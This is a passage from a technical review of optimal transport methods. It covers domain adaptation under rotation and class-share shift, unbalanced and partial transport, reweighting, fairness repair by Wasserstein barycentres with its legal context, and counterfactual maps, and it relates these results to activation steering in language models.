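The simplest drift that least movement misses is therefore a 90-degree rotation. Suppose the source is a round Gaussian cloud centred on zero, with mugs on the right and keyboards on the left. The rotation puts the mugs at the top and the keyboards at the bottom. The cloud as a whole keeps the same distribution, so the least-movement map is the identity and leaves every labelled point where it was. A classifier trained on those points still separates left from right, and it misclassifies half the target. The Wasserstein distance between the two clouds is zero, so the fit looks perfect. No other method could do better from the unlabelled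 points alone, since they are equally consistent with a rotation by any angle or with no drift at all.

Courty and colleagues ran a similar test on two interlocking crescents, one for each class, with the target rotated by various angles. The table gives the share of target points that the classifier got wrong. The last column gives the results with an added penalty based on the source labels.

| rotation | no adaptation | least-movement plan | plan with class penalty |
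|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 40° | 31.2% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| 50° | 40.0% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| 70° | 76.4% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| 90° | 82.8% | 50.7% | 50.8% |

Transport worked well for small rotations, although the theorem does not cover them. At 90 degrees it did no better than chance. Courty and colleagues point out that a quarter turn in the other direction, with the labels swapped, would have produced a similar cloud of points.

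### The cheapest plan was not the most accurate

The class penalty discourages plans in which one target point receives mass from source points of different classes. For each target point, it groups the incoming amounts by source class, computes the Euclidean length of each group as a vector, and adds up the lengths. A target point that receives half a unit from each of two mugs adds $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ to the penalty, while one that receives half a unit each from a mug and a keyboard adds $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

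Courty and colleagues compared the exact least-movement plan with an entropic plan, and with an entropic plan that adds the class penalty. They tested all three on handwritten digits from two collections, faces photographed in four poses, and objects from four image sources. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| | no adaptation | exact plan | entropic plan | class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
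| digits | 48.7 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| faces | 26.2 | 50.5 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| objects | 28.5 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 47.7 |

The exact plan has the lowest transport cost by definition, yet it was the least accurate of the three on every task. In one direction between the digit collections, it lowered accuracy from 58.3 per cent without adaptation to 49.3. An exact plan between samples ties each point to one or a few neighbours, so it may fit noise in the sample that the entropic plan averages out. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exact plan, because Courty and colleagues used labelled target images to tune the strength of the penalties, and the exact plan has no such setting.

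They also transported activations from an image-recognition network, which is closer to steering. On the object images, accuracy rose from 65.2 per cent without adaptation to 83.6 with the entropic plan and 88.2 with the class penalty. So transport between sets of activations can match classes well, at least when the sets contain the same classes and the plan uses the labels.

Using a few target labels to constrain the plan helps even more. In another test on the object images, Courty and colleagues revealed the labels of three target images per class. When they used these labels only to train the final classifier, accuracy with the entropic plan was 41.8 per cent. When they also prevented the plan from matching those images with source images of other classes, accuracy rose to 54.8 per cent.

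### Putting the labels into the cost

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, match points and labels together. The target labels are missing, so they use the predictions of the classifier $f$ that they are training. Matching a source point $x$ with label $y$ to a target point $x'$ costs

$$\alpha\,\|x - x'\|^2 + \mathcal{L}(y, f(x')),$$

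where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the disagreement between the labels and $\alpha$ sets the weight of distance. The method alternates between two steps. It finds the cheapest plan for the current classifier, then retrains the classifier so that each target point's prediction agrees with the labels of the source points matched to it.

They prove that, with high probability, the target error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) \le W_1 + \text{sampling error} + \mathrm{err}_S(f^*) + \mathrm{err}_T(f^*) + kM\phi(\lambda).$$

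The first term is the Wasserstein distance, under the cost above, between the labelled source and the target with its predicted labels. The function $f^*$ has the lowest combined error on source and target among functions that satisfy a smoothness condition. The last term is small if the plan rarely pairs nearby points to which $f^*$ gives very different labels. In that term, $k$ limits how fast the loss can vary, $M$ is the largest possible difference between any two values of $f^*$, and $\lambda$ equals $\alpha/k$.

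The method can minimise only the first term. In the quarter-turn example, a classifier that keeps the old left-right division makes that term zero. But the source and target labels disagree on half of the plane, so any single classifier's source and target errors must add up to at least 0.5. The guarantee still holds but is no longer useful, and nobody could discover this without target labels.

### When the shares differ

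A drift can also change how common each class is. The class penalty requires each class to have the same share in the source as in the target, although Courty and colleagues (2015) report that small differences do little harm in practice. Larger differences cause a failure that is more common than a quarter turn and easier to overlook.

Suppose each activation has two coordinates, one for topic and one for the behaviour an editor wants to change. Topics A and B are 10 units apart, and the behaviour has to change by 1 unit.

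| | source position | source share | target position | target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| topic A | (0, 0) | 70% | (0, 1) | 30% |
| topic B | (10, 0) | 30% | (10, 1) | 70% |

The edit that the editor wants moves every point by 1 unit and leaves its topic alone. But the target has room for only 30 per cent of the points in topic A, and 70 per cent start there. The cheapest plan therefore sends 40 per cent of all points from topic A to topic B, and the average squared cost is

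$$0.6 \times 1^2 + 0.4 \times (10^2 + 1^2) = 0.6 + 40.4 = 41.$$

Only 1 of the 41 pays for the change in behaviour.

Every other map or plan that reaches the target also has to send at least 40 per cent of the points across, so using the least-movement map does not cause the problem here. *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2021) proves that any map turning one distribution into the other causes a label mismatch at least as large as the difference in class shares. The target in this example is itself wrong for the editor's purpose, whereas in the quarter turn the target was right and the least-movement map was the wrong one.

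The difference of means has the same problem. The source mean is (3, 0) and the target mean is (7, 1), so the fixed vector is (4, 1). Adding it moves every activation four times as far in topic as in behaviour, and leaves them all where neither topic lies. The straight line that AcT fits to the topic coordinate moves the points in topic A by 5.7 units and does not move those in topic B.

Even a slight imbalance matters when the topics are far apart. If the shares differ by one percentage point, moving that 1 per cent of points 10 units adds $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$ to the average squared distance, as much as the whole change in behaviour does.

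These domain-adaptation studies do not steer language models, so applying their results to steering is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same for activations as for any other points. If the toxic examples are mostly about politics and the harmless ones mostly about sport, a full transport map will give some political sentences the activations of sports sentences, and a fixed vector will push every sentence part of the way towards sport.

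Two small sets can differ in topic by chance even when they are drawn from the same pool. LinEAS used 32 sentences in each set. If half the pool is about each topic, the shares in two samples of that size will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. With the distances in the earlier example, this would add about 1 unit of topic to the difference of means, as much as the behaviour contributes. With 700 sentences in each set, the average chance shift in topic falls to about 0.2 units.

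### Large classes absorb the surplus

With only two topics, any surplus from one must go to the other. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens with more classes. The source was a set of cells that biologists had separated from a tissue and labelled by type. The target was a set of cells from the same tissue, measured in place by a different technique. Each target cell was assigned the type that sent it the most mass.

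The standard plan gives every source cell equal weight, so each cell type sends out mass in proportion to how common it is in the source. When Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues reweighted the source cells to match the true composition of the target, the share of cells with the right label rose from 39 to 72 per cent, and macro-F1 rose from 0.322 to 0.623. F1 combines the share of a type's cells that the method finds with the share of its labels for that type that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this over the types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

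The plan assigned too many cells to the largest type, a group of immune cells. It identified 95 per cent of the cells of that type, but only 19 per cent of the cells it labelled as that type belonged there. It identified only 5 per cent of the cells that line blood vessels, though all of its labels for that type were correct. A simple vote among each cell's nearest source neighbours, using the same representation without transport, reached a macro-F1 of 0.553, so a poor representation of the cells can't explain these errors.

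Under least movement, the class that absorbed most of a starved class's mass was the largest in the source in 30 of 33 cases, and it was never the nearest. This is probably because the missing mass can come only from classes that have some to spare, and a near neighbour may have none. The pattern was weaker on Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of object in four styles. Size again predicted where the mass went better than distance did, but nearer classes absorbed somewhat more than distant ones.

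These mistakes are hard to notice. In 30 of the 33 cases, the wrong labels were confident, with about 85 per cent of the usual confidence. Five methods for detecting doubtful labels from the plan's output met the researchers' standard in only 10 of 135 tests. A plan can therefore look decisive because it has labelled members of a small class as members of a large one.

### Leaving some mass unmatched

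Fatras, Naganuma and Mitliagkas (2022), in *Optimal Transport Meets Noisy Label Robust Loss and MixUp Regularization*, call the alignment of samples with different labels "negative transfer". They note that training in small batches makes it worse. Even if the full data sets have the same mix of classes, a batch of source images may come mostly from one class and a batch of target images mostly from another.

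One remedy is unbalanced transport, which lets the plan miss the prescribed totals at a price:

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \int \|x-y\|^2\, d\pi(x,y) + \tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,|\, \mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,|\, \nu)\big].$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the amounts the plan actually sends out and delivers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far they are from the source and target distributions. A very large $\tau$ gives ordinary transport, while a small $\tau$ allows the plan to leave mass in place if it would have to move far.

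In the example with two topics, no mass crosses between topics while $\tau$ is below about 118. At $\tau = 10$, the plan moves about 44 per cent of the total mass within each topic and drops the rest. Every point's average destination is then exactly 1 unit away, as the editor wanted. At $\tau = 0.1$, the plan moves less than 1 per cent of the mass, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. The range of suitable values is wide only because the topics are far apart. If they were 2 units apart, mass would begin to cross at a $\tau$ of about 4.7. Unbalanced transport therefore works only if wrong matches require clearly more movement than right ones, and someone has to choose $\tau$ without seeing the target labels.

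Partial transport moves only a fixed fraction of the mass, which the user has to set. *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation* (2021) applies it to domain adaptation. In the example, any fraction up to 60 per cent avoids crossings, but at 70 per cent a tenth of the mass goes to the wrong topic. To choose a good fraction, the user therefore has to know how much the two compositions overlap.

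Fatras and colleagues warn that unbalanced transport still leaves some wrong matches. They treat these as mislabelled training examples and train the classifier with two techniques that make it less sensitive to wrong labels. This may protect a classifier, but someone who edits a model by applying the map itself would still move the wrongly matched points to the wrong place.

Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues measured how much relaxing the totals helps. Their standard plan already relaxed them moderately ($\tau = 1$). The table shows how other choices changed the average share of each class that the method found on Office-Home. "Starved" classes had fewer than 0.15 source images per target image.

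| change to the plan | starved classes | other classes |
|---|---|---|
| source weights match the target's composition | +0.366 | +0.016 |
| equal total weight for every class | +0.274 | +0.038 |
| very relaxed totals ($\tau = 0.01$) | +0.208 | +0.053 |
| exact totals | −0.021 | −0.013 |
| three times the entropic penalty | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| matching weights, given to the wrong classes | −0.015 | −0.079 |

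Relaxing the totals recovered a little over half of the gain from using the right composition. It lets the plan depart from the source's class shares but does not indicate which classes need more mass. Once the weights were right, relaxing the totals brought no significant further gain.

### Reweighting, and what it needs to know

Reweighting multiplies each source point's weight by the ratio of its class's share in the target to that class's share in the source. In the example, points in topic A get a weight of $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ and those in topic B get $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$. The source mean then becomes (7, 0), the difference of means becomes (0, 1), and the least-movement plan keeps every point in its own topic, with a transport cost of 1. Reweighting works for fixed vectors as well as for transport maps.

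Its justification relies on "label shift", the assumption that the class shares change but each class looks the same in both settings. That rarely holds for raw images from two cameras. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume only that each class looks the same in a suitable representation of the data. They prove that, if this holds, a classifier's error rates on source and target add up to at most twice its error rate on its worst source class.

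Aligning the two distributions without reweighting can cause classification errors. Suppose a representation makes the source and target in the example indistinguishable, and a classifier identifies the topic of every source point correctly. It will assign 70 per cent of the target points to topic A, although only 30 per cent belong there, so it must misclassify at least 40 per cent of all target points. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove more generally that when class shares differ between source and target, closer alignment raises the lower limit on the combined error across the two.

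In one test on Office-Home, 70 per cent of the source images were discarded from half of the classes. A method that trains a representation until source and target look alike reached 51.8 per cent accuracy, hardly better than the 51.3 per cent without adaptation. The same method reached 57.6 per cent with estimated class weights and 60.9 per cent with the true weights.

In domain adaptation the target's topic shares are unknown, and each way of estimating them relies on a different assumption. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the classifier's error rates on the source. Suppose it gets 90 per cent of each of two topics right and assigns 34 per cent of the target points to topic A. If the true share of topic A is $a$, then $0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.34$, which gives $a = 0.3$. The calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates for each topic are the same on the target as on the source.

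Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift*, instead choose the class weights that bring the reweighted source closest to the target in Wasserstein distance. They prove that this recovers the true class shares if each class has the same distribution in both settings and no class is a mixture of the others. The example breaks the first condition, since both topics shift by 1 unit, but the method still works because the shift is small and the same for both. If topic A has weight $p$, the squared distance is $1 + 100\,|p - 0.3|$, which is smallest at the correct value, $p = 0.3$.

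To handle larger changes in the classes, Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, divide the target into as many clusters as there are classes. They then match the clusters one to one with the source classes so that the total distance is as small as possible. Every cluster counts equally, whatever its size, so a large class cannot absorb a small one. The cluster sizes then give each class's share of the target. For this to work, the clusters must correspond to real classes, and the matching with the least total distance must be the correct one, which a large rotation could prevent.

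Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues compared several estimators of the target's class shares. Three of them infer the shares from a classifier's predictions on the target and assume that each class looks the same in both settings. On the cell data, they closed only 5 to 18 per cent of the gap in overall accuracy between the standard plan and one with the true composition. The assumption fails there because the two measuring techniques make the same type of cell look different. A first guess from a nearest-neighbour vote closed 69 per cent of the gap. On Office-Home, the method of Redko and colleagues did best, closing 59 per cent. The estimate does not have to be very accurate. Moving the weights 30 per cent of the way from the source's composition to the target's gave half of the improvement for starved classes.

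On Office-Home, even correct weights lowered the share of images that the method found by up to 0.18 in the classes with the most source images per target image. Giving every class equal weight instead of estimating the weights is riskier. In one set of cells, it raised average accuracy across cell types from 33 to 59 per cent but lowered overall accuracy from 48 to 35 per cent, because it took mass away from types that were common.

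An editor who steers a language model has an advantage over these researchers, because the editor can label both sets of sentences. Before fitting any map, the editor can tag every sentence by topic, count each topic's share of each set, and reweight one set to match the other, although this balances only the tagged attributes.

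## What does fairness repair preserve, and what does it lose?

Fairness repair hides an attribute, unlike reweighting, which balances one that an editor has tagged. It changes data about people, such as test scores or working hours, only as much as needed to stop anyone telling from the new data who belongs to which group. The hidden attribute, usually sex or ethnicity, is called the protected attribute. Concept erasure hides attributes in activations in the same way, but in fairness repair each point represents a person, and researchers and lawyers have argued in detail about what a repaired record should keep.

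### Equal ranks, equal scores

The idea comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped a company from choosing workers by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, because these seemingly neutral requirements had very different results for black and white candidates. Lawyers call this disparate impact. A common rule of thumb is that disparate impact exists when one group's selection rate is at most 80 per cent of the other's.

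Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connected this rule to prediction. Suppose an employer selects 40 per cent of minority candidates and 50 per cent of the others. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess that selected candidates belong to the majority and rejected ones to the minority. This guess is wrong for 40 per cent of the minority and 50 per cent of the majority, an average of 45 per cent, where chance would give 50. So if no classifier can beat chance at guessing the group from a data set, no selection rule based on those data alone can favour either group, and a repair that achieves this works for any rule later applied to the data.

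Their repair treats each numerical column separately. It finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and gives the person the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, with scores distributed as $N(50, 10^2)$ and $N(60, 20^2)$. Averaging the two groups' scores at every rank gives $N(55, 15^2)$.

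| | group A | group B |
|---|---|---|
| repaired score | $55 + 1.5(x-50)$ | $55 + 0.75(x-60)$ |
| 30 becomes | 25 | 32.5 |
| 40 becomes | 40 | 40 |
| 70 becomes | 85 | 62.5 |
| share above 70 before repair | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| share above 70 after repair | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Both maps increase with the score, so everyone keeps their rank within their own group. But two people from different groups who both scored 70 end up 22.5 points apart. Selecting everyone with a repaired score above 70 is the same as using cut-offs of 60 for group A and 80 for group B on the original scores. Between people with the same original score, repair favours the one in group A, which has the lower average, if that score is above 40. Below 40 it favours the one in group B, because B's scores are more spread out.

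### The barycentre

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, extended the method to several columns at once. Averaging at equal ranks makes no sense for points in a plane, which have no natural order, but the average distribution has another description that does generalise. The Wasserstein barycentre of two distributions $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ is the distribution $\bar\nu$ that minimises

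$$w_A\,W_2(\mu_A,\nu)^2 + w_B\,W_2(\mu_B,\nu)^2$$

over all distributions $\nu$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. It lies on the least-movement path from $\mu_A$ to $\mu_B$, a fraction $w_B$ of the way along. Total repair sends each group to the barycentre by its own least-movement map. In the example, this costs an average squared movement of 50, against 100 for moving group A all the way to group B's distribution.

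Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, proved that total repair gives all groups the same distribution while moving people's scores as little as possible in mean square. It also changes the differences between members of the same group as little as possible by the same measure. But a gap of 10 points still becomes 15 in group A and 7.5 in group B.

Minimising the average moves members of the smaller group further. If group A were 10 per cent of the population, the barycentre would be $N(59, 19^2)$, and the root-mean-square movement of its members would be nine times that of group B's. A repairer who thinks this unfair can use the halfway distribution whatever the group sizes. Both groups then move equally far, but the total movement is larger.

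Zehlike and colleagues tested total repair on the admission-test scores of 21,792 American law students. Black students' share of the top 500 by original score was less than a fifth of their share of the whole data set. After repair, the two shares were about equal. Agreement with the original ranking, measured with most weight on the top places, fell by at most 1.2 per cent. But this measure treats the original ranking as correct. The data also contain first-year grades, which could have been used to test whether the repaired scores predicted success at law school any less well than the original scores.

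Zehlike and colleagues' software also caused changes that the theory does not predict. With the repair set to zero, every score should have stayed the same, but only 72 per cent of the original top 600 remained there. They attribute such errors to groups that are small or have little spread, and advise against using the method to choose only ten to a hundred people.

Repair can also start from pairs of people instead of groups. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) limits how far apart the repaired scores in each chosen pair can be, and minimises the largest change to any score. If two people with scores of 0 and 1 must score the same, both get 0.5, while a third person with no such constraint keeps a score of 0.2. In the example with groups A and B, group repair changes every score except 40. The pairwise method protects equal treatment directly, but someone has to decide which people are alike,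 and it gives no guarantee about groups as a whole.

### How much accuracy can repair cost?

del Barrio and colleagues give an upper limit. Let $\eta_s(x)$ be the probability that a person in group $s$ with data $x$ succeeds, for example by repaying a loan, and assume that its slope never exceeds $K$ in either group. The lost accuracy is the error rate of the best classifier on the repaired data, minus that of the best classifier on the original data and group labels. The theorem limits it to

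$$2\sqrt{2}\,K\,\sqrt{w_A w_B}\;W_2(\mu_A,\mu_B).$$

(The last line of the printed derivation has $\sqrt{2}K w_A w_B W_2^2$, which does not follow from the line before it.)

The argument applies the second section's ceiling with $\eta_s$ as the readout. With the original data, the best classifier predicts success whenever $\eta_s(x)$ is above one half. Applying the same rule at the repaired point $T_s(x)$ changes the prediction only if $\eta_s$ crosses one half between $x$ and $T_s(x)$. In that case, the extra error for that person is $|2\eta_s(x) - 1|$, which is at most twice the change in $\eta_s$, and so at most $2K$ times the distance moved. Averaging over everyone gives a slightly better bound than the one stated, without the factor $\sqrt2$. In the example with groups A and B, if each point of score raises the chance of success by at most one percentage point, repair lowers accuracy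 by at most 14 percentage points.

But the argument needs a condition that the theorem does not state. To use $\eta_s$ at the repaired point, the classifier must know the group $s$, which repair is meant to hide. The bound therefore holds if the classifier still receives the group label, or if $\eta$ is the same function for both groups. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose the two groups are equally large and have identical score distributions, but 90 per cent of group B repay their loans and only 10 per cent of group A do, whatever their score. Repair leaves every score unchanged, so the bound is essentially zero. Yet hiding the group raises the lowest achievable error rate from 10 to 50 per cent.

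A defender of repair would say that a fair lender should give up this accuracy, since it comes entirely from judging people by their group. Feldman and colleagues similarly argue that lower accuracy may be the desired result if a classifier was accurate because past decisions were discriminatory. Neither argument helps someone editing a model who wants to preserve all its other abilities, because the bound does not protect information that depends on the group.

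### Repairing part of the way

Partial repair uses the same interpolation as steering at partial transport strength, so each value moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its destination. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a score of 70 becomes 77.5 in group A and 66.25 in group B. Zehlike and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a choice between two views of the data. Setting it to 0 assumes that the scores accurately reflect people's merits ("what you see is what you get"), while setting it to 1 assumes that any difference between the groups is due to bias ("we're all equal").

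Partial repair can move two groups most of the way together and still leave them fully distinguishable. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, one group is spread evenly between $K$ and $K+1$ and the other between $-K-1$ and $-K$. Partial repair brings the two intervals closer together, but they do not overlap until $\lambda$ exceeds $2K/(2K+1)$, which is 0.952 for $K = 10$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the Wasserstein distance between the groups has fallen by 95 per cent, but a simple cut-off still identifies everyone's group. Similarly, an editor who steers a model at 95 per cent strength could be wrong to assume that only 5 per cent of the concept is left.

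They therefore propose random repair, which gives each person the full repair with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves the record unchanged. At $\lambda = 0.95$, any classifier that tries to guess the group has an average error of at least 47.5 per cent, however far apart the groups were. In a test that predicted high incomes by logistic regression, random repair needed a $\lambda$ of 0.3 to reach the 80 per cent rule, compared with 0.55 for interpolation, and the classifier made slightly fewer errors. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, both methods needed 0.5. The drawback is that two people with identical records may receive different treatment by chance.

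*FairPOT* (2025) aligns only part of the scores across groups, which lets the user balance fairness against how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones.

### Columns that match one by one

Feldman and colleagues' repair does not change the relations between columns. Suppose two columns both follow $N(0,1)$ in each group, but their correlation is 0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B. The repair does nothing, because each column already has the same distribution in both groups. But the product of the two columns is usually positive in group A and negative in group B, so its sign still identifies the group 80 per cent of the time. Steering methods that treat each coordinate separately also fail to remove such differences.

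Joint repair closes it in principle. del Barrio and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Adult data, a standard set of American census records, with income above $50,000 as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. They trained classifiers on five unrepaired columns and applied them to 2,500 repaired test records. The table gives the error rate, then the ratio of women's to men's rates of predicted high income.

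| repair | logistic regression | random forest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.6% / 0.50 | 16.8% / 0.48 |
| each column separately | 21.3% / 0.94 | 21.5% / 1.09 |
| joint, averaged destinations | 21.8% / 0.94 | 22.7% / 1.10 |
| joint, split records | 20.8% / 1.00 | 20.5% / 1.00 |

Joint repair did better only when it split each record into several weighted copies, one for every destination in the transport plan. Moving each record to the average of its destinations made the two groups similar but not identical, a weakness shared by the averaged plans in clustered steering. The evidence against repairing columns separately is weak here, because the confidence intervals for the ratio include 1 and the differences in error between the repairs are small for a test of this size. The random forest more clearly lost at least 3.7 percentage points under every repair, though some of that loss may come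 from training on unrepaired data and testing on repaired data.

Separate maps are also easier to estimate, which is why Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, repair each feature on its own. But they measure the remaining dependence one feature at a time, so they cannot detect a group difference in the correlations between features.

### Equal distributions, unequal errors

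Perfect repair equalises selection rates, but when the groups' true success rates differ, it cannot equalise error rates as well. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B are qualified for a job, and an employer can rank the members of each group perfectly. If the employer hires the top 40 per cent of each group, a third of the qualified people in group A are rejected. In group B, every qualified person is hired, along with a seventh of the unqualified.

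The conflict goes deeper than this one criterion, as Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, explain with a result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is truly positive, and let $x$ and $y$ be the average scores of its negative and positive members. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal $p$:

$$x(1-p) + yp = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = p\,(1 + x - y).$$

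Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, both requirements can hold only with perfect prediction, where $x = 0$ and $y = 1$.

They respond by letting the user choose a compromise. They construct three score distributions, one each for calibration, balance among positives and balance among negatives, and use transport to interpolate between them. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) also allows a different target. It randomly changes only the disadvantaged group's inputs to reduce a chosen gap, such as the gap in false negatives. To measure such gaps, both approaches need records of who was truly positive, and these may also be biased. Arrests, for example, are an imperfect record of crimes. Repair towards equal selection rates does not use outcomes, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the recorded ones.

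### Which differences should survive?

Repair removes every difference between the groups, including any that someone may want to keep. Suppose that in both groups graduates score 70 and non-graduates score 50, but 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are graduates. If the groups are the same size, total repair lowers a third of group A's graduates to 60 and raises a third of group B's non-graduates to 60. The previous section described the same problem of unequal class shares, with topic in place of education.

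Langbridge and colleagues avoid it by repairing the data separately for people with and without a college education, which changes nobody's score in the example. They argue that unequal access to education is a problem for society, and that data repair should remove only the differences that remain between equally educated people. But the requirement in the *Griggs* case was a high-school diploma. If past discrimination caused the gap in education, conditioning on education preserves the effects of that discrimination.

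No theorem can settle which differences are legitimate. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026), which applies transport to matching problems, calls the choice of fairness target a "political, philosophical and ethical decision". In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike and colleagues suggest strong repair where a decision shapes people's future opportunities, as in college admissions, and weaker repair where it mainly rewards past performance. They also warn that repair can backfire when a usually disadvantaged group does better than the barycentre, because moving the group there takes away part of its advantage.

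### Repair has to know the group

A score of 70 becomes 85 or 62.5 depending on the group, so whoever applies the map has to know each person's group. Ordinary LEACE doesn't need this information because it uses the same formula for every input, but it equalises only the group means.

Many records do not include the protected attribute. Langbridge and colleagues assume that one can estimate it with little error, but do not cover how. A wrong guess can cause a large error in the repaired score. For example, a member of group B with a score of 70 would receive 22.5 points too many if their group were guessed wrong.

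Using the attribute may also be illegal. Zehlike and colleagues explain that European and American courts have allowed such corrections more readily while an organisation is designing a test than after candidates have their results. At that later stage, European law forbids automatic and unconditional preference for a protected group. They defend repair on the grounds that it sets no fixed quota, considers each person's qualifications and can leave the final decision to a human reviewer. This defence is more convincing for partial repair, because total repair gives large groups equal selection rates at any cut-off, which has much the same effect as a proportional quota. Their account of American law predates the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

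Needing a group label is less of a problem when only the training data is repaired. An organisation can then use the label while building a classifier and leave it out when making decisions. But new applicants' data is unrepaired, and the classifier's guarantee applies only to repaired data.

### People who were not in the sample

A transport plan computed between two samples covers only the records in those samples. Langbridge and colleagues fit their maps to a small set of labelled records and extend them to a large archive. For each feature, they estimate the two groups' distributions on a grid of values and compute a plan from each group to the distribution halfway between them. When a new value falls between two grid points, as it usually does, the method picks one of the points at random, favouring the nearer, and then draws a destination at random from that point's row of the plan.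 Two people with the same age, sex and education can therefore end up with different repaired ages.

They measured how strongly each feature still depended on the protected attribute among people with the same level of education, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. A value of zero means no dependence.

| | labelled sample, before / after | archive, before / after |
|---|---|---|
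| simulated feature 1 | 7.49 / 0.09 | 6.28 / 0.39 |
| simulated feature 2 | 7.27 / 0.09 | 6.38 / 0.44 |
| Adult, age | 1.11 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.31 |
| Adult, hours worked | 2.70 / 0.53 | 1.31 / 0.37 |

In the simulation, 500 labelled records were enough to repair 5,000 new ones, though less completely than the labelled ones. On the Adult data, with 10,000 labelled records and 35,222 others, more than half of the group dependence in age remained after repair. The method assumes that the new records come from the same population as the labelled ones. Langbridge and colleagues leave the question of damage to the data for future work, so these figures measure how much group information the repair removed, but not how much other information it preserved.

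De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the map to new people without randomness. They construct a convex function whose gradient matches the sample's map, smooth it, and use the gradient of the smoothed function for them. The extension therefore keeps the form Brenier's theorem requires, and on a single column it never reverses the order of two members of the same group. With 200 sampled and 40 new people per group, the extension took 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for recomputing the whole plan.

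On simulated data, repairing one of five columns raised the ratio between the groups' selection rates for all three types of classifier, but accuracy usually fell. With logistic regression, for example, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.76 and accuracy fell from 82 to 75 per cent. They then repaired the credit amount in 1,000 German credit records to reduce differences between people aged 25 or under and everyone else. The table gives the ratio, then the accuracy, each averaged over ten splits of the data.

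| | logistic regression | decision tree | gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| no repair | 0.75 / 72.1% | 0.89 / 71.6% | 0.78 / 75.7% |
| extension without smoothing | 0.74 / 72.9% | 0.89 / 72.2% | 0.81 / 74.7% |
| smoothed extension | 0.79 / 72.4% | 0.79 / 72.4% | 0.93 / 73.7% |
| smoothed for large amounts only | 0.78 / 72.5% | 0.88 / 72.2% | 0.84 / 74.0% |

Only gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, improved much, and smoothing made the decision tree less fair. Most changes are no larger than the variation between splits. De-Diego and colleagues recommend that experts in the field choose which columns to repair, and one column out of more than twenty may have been too few. They conclude that accuracy did not fall, but always predicting the more common outcome would be right 70 per cent of the time, so these classifiers had little accuracy to lose.

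## Does each input end up where it would be if only the target behaviour differed?

A transport map guarantees only that the edited activations, as a population, match the target distribution. It does not guarantee that the edited activation of an insult is the one the model would have computed if the sentence had made the same point politely. An edit could match the target distribution perfectly and still produce the wrong activation for almost every sentence. The same problem arises when a map moves one group's records onto another group's distribution, because the new record it gives each person may not be the one that person would have had in the other group.

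### What a counterpart is

Questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different are called counterfactual. Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, give them a precise meaning. Such a model consists of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from background factors that nobody observes. Let $z$ be 0 for the source behaviour and 1 for the target behaviour, and let $u$ stand for everything else that shapes an activation, such as its topic and length. Then

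$$x = f_z(u).$$

To find the counterpart of a source activation $x$, infer $u$ from $x$, set $z$ to 1, keep $u$ as it was and recompute. If $f_0$ has an inverse, this gives

$$T^*(x) = f_1(f_0^{-1}(x)).$$

The first section's two maps, $2 + 0.5x$ and $2 - 0.5x$, show how the least-movement map can fail. Let $u$ follow $N(0,1)$ and let $f_0(u) = u$. If $f_1(u) = 2 + 0.5u$, the least-movement map sends every input to its true counterpart. If $f_1(u) = 2 - 0.5u$, the same map is wrong for every input except $x = 0$, and its average error of 0.8 exceeds the target's standard deviation of 0.5. Both mechanisms produce the same two distributions, so no number of unpaired samples is enough to detect the error.

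### When the least-movement map is the causal one

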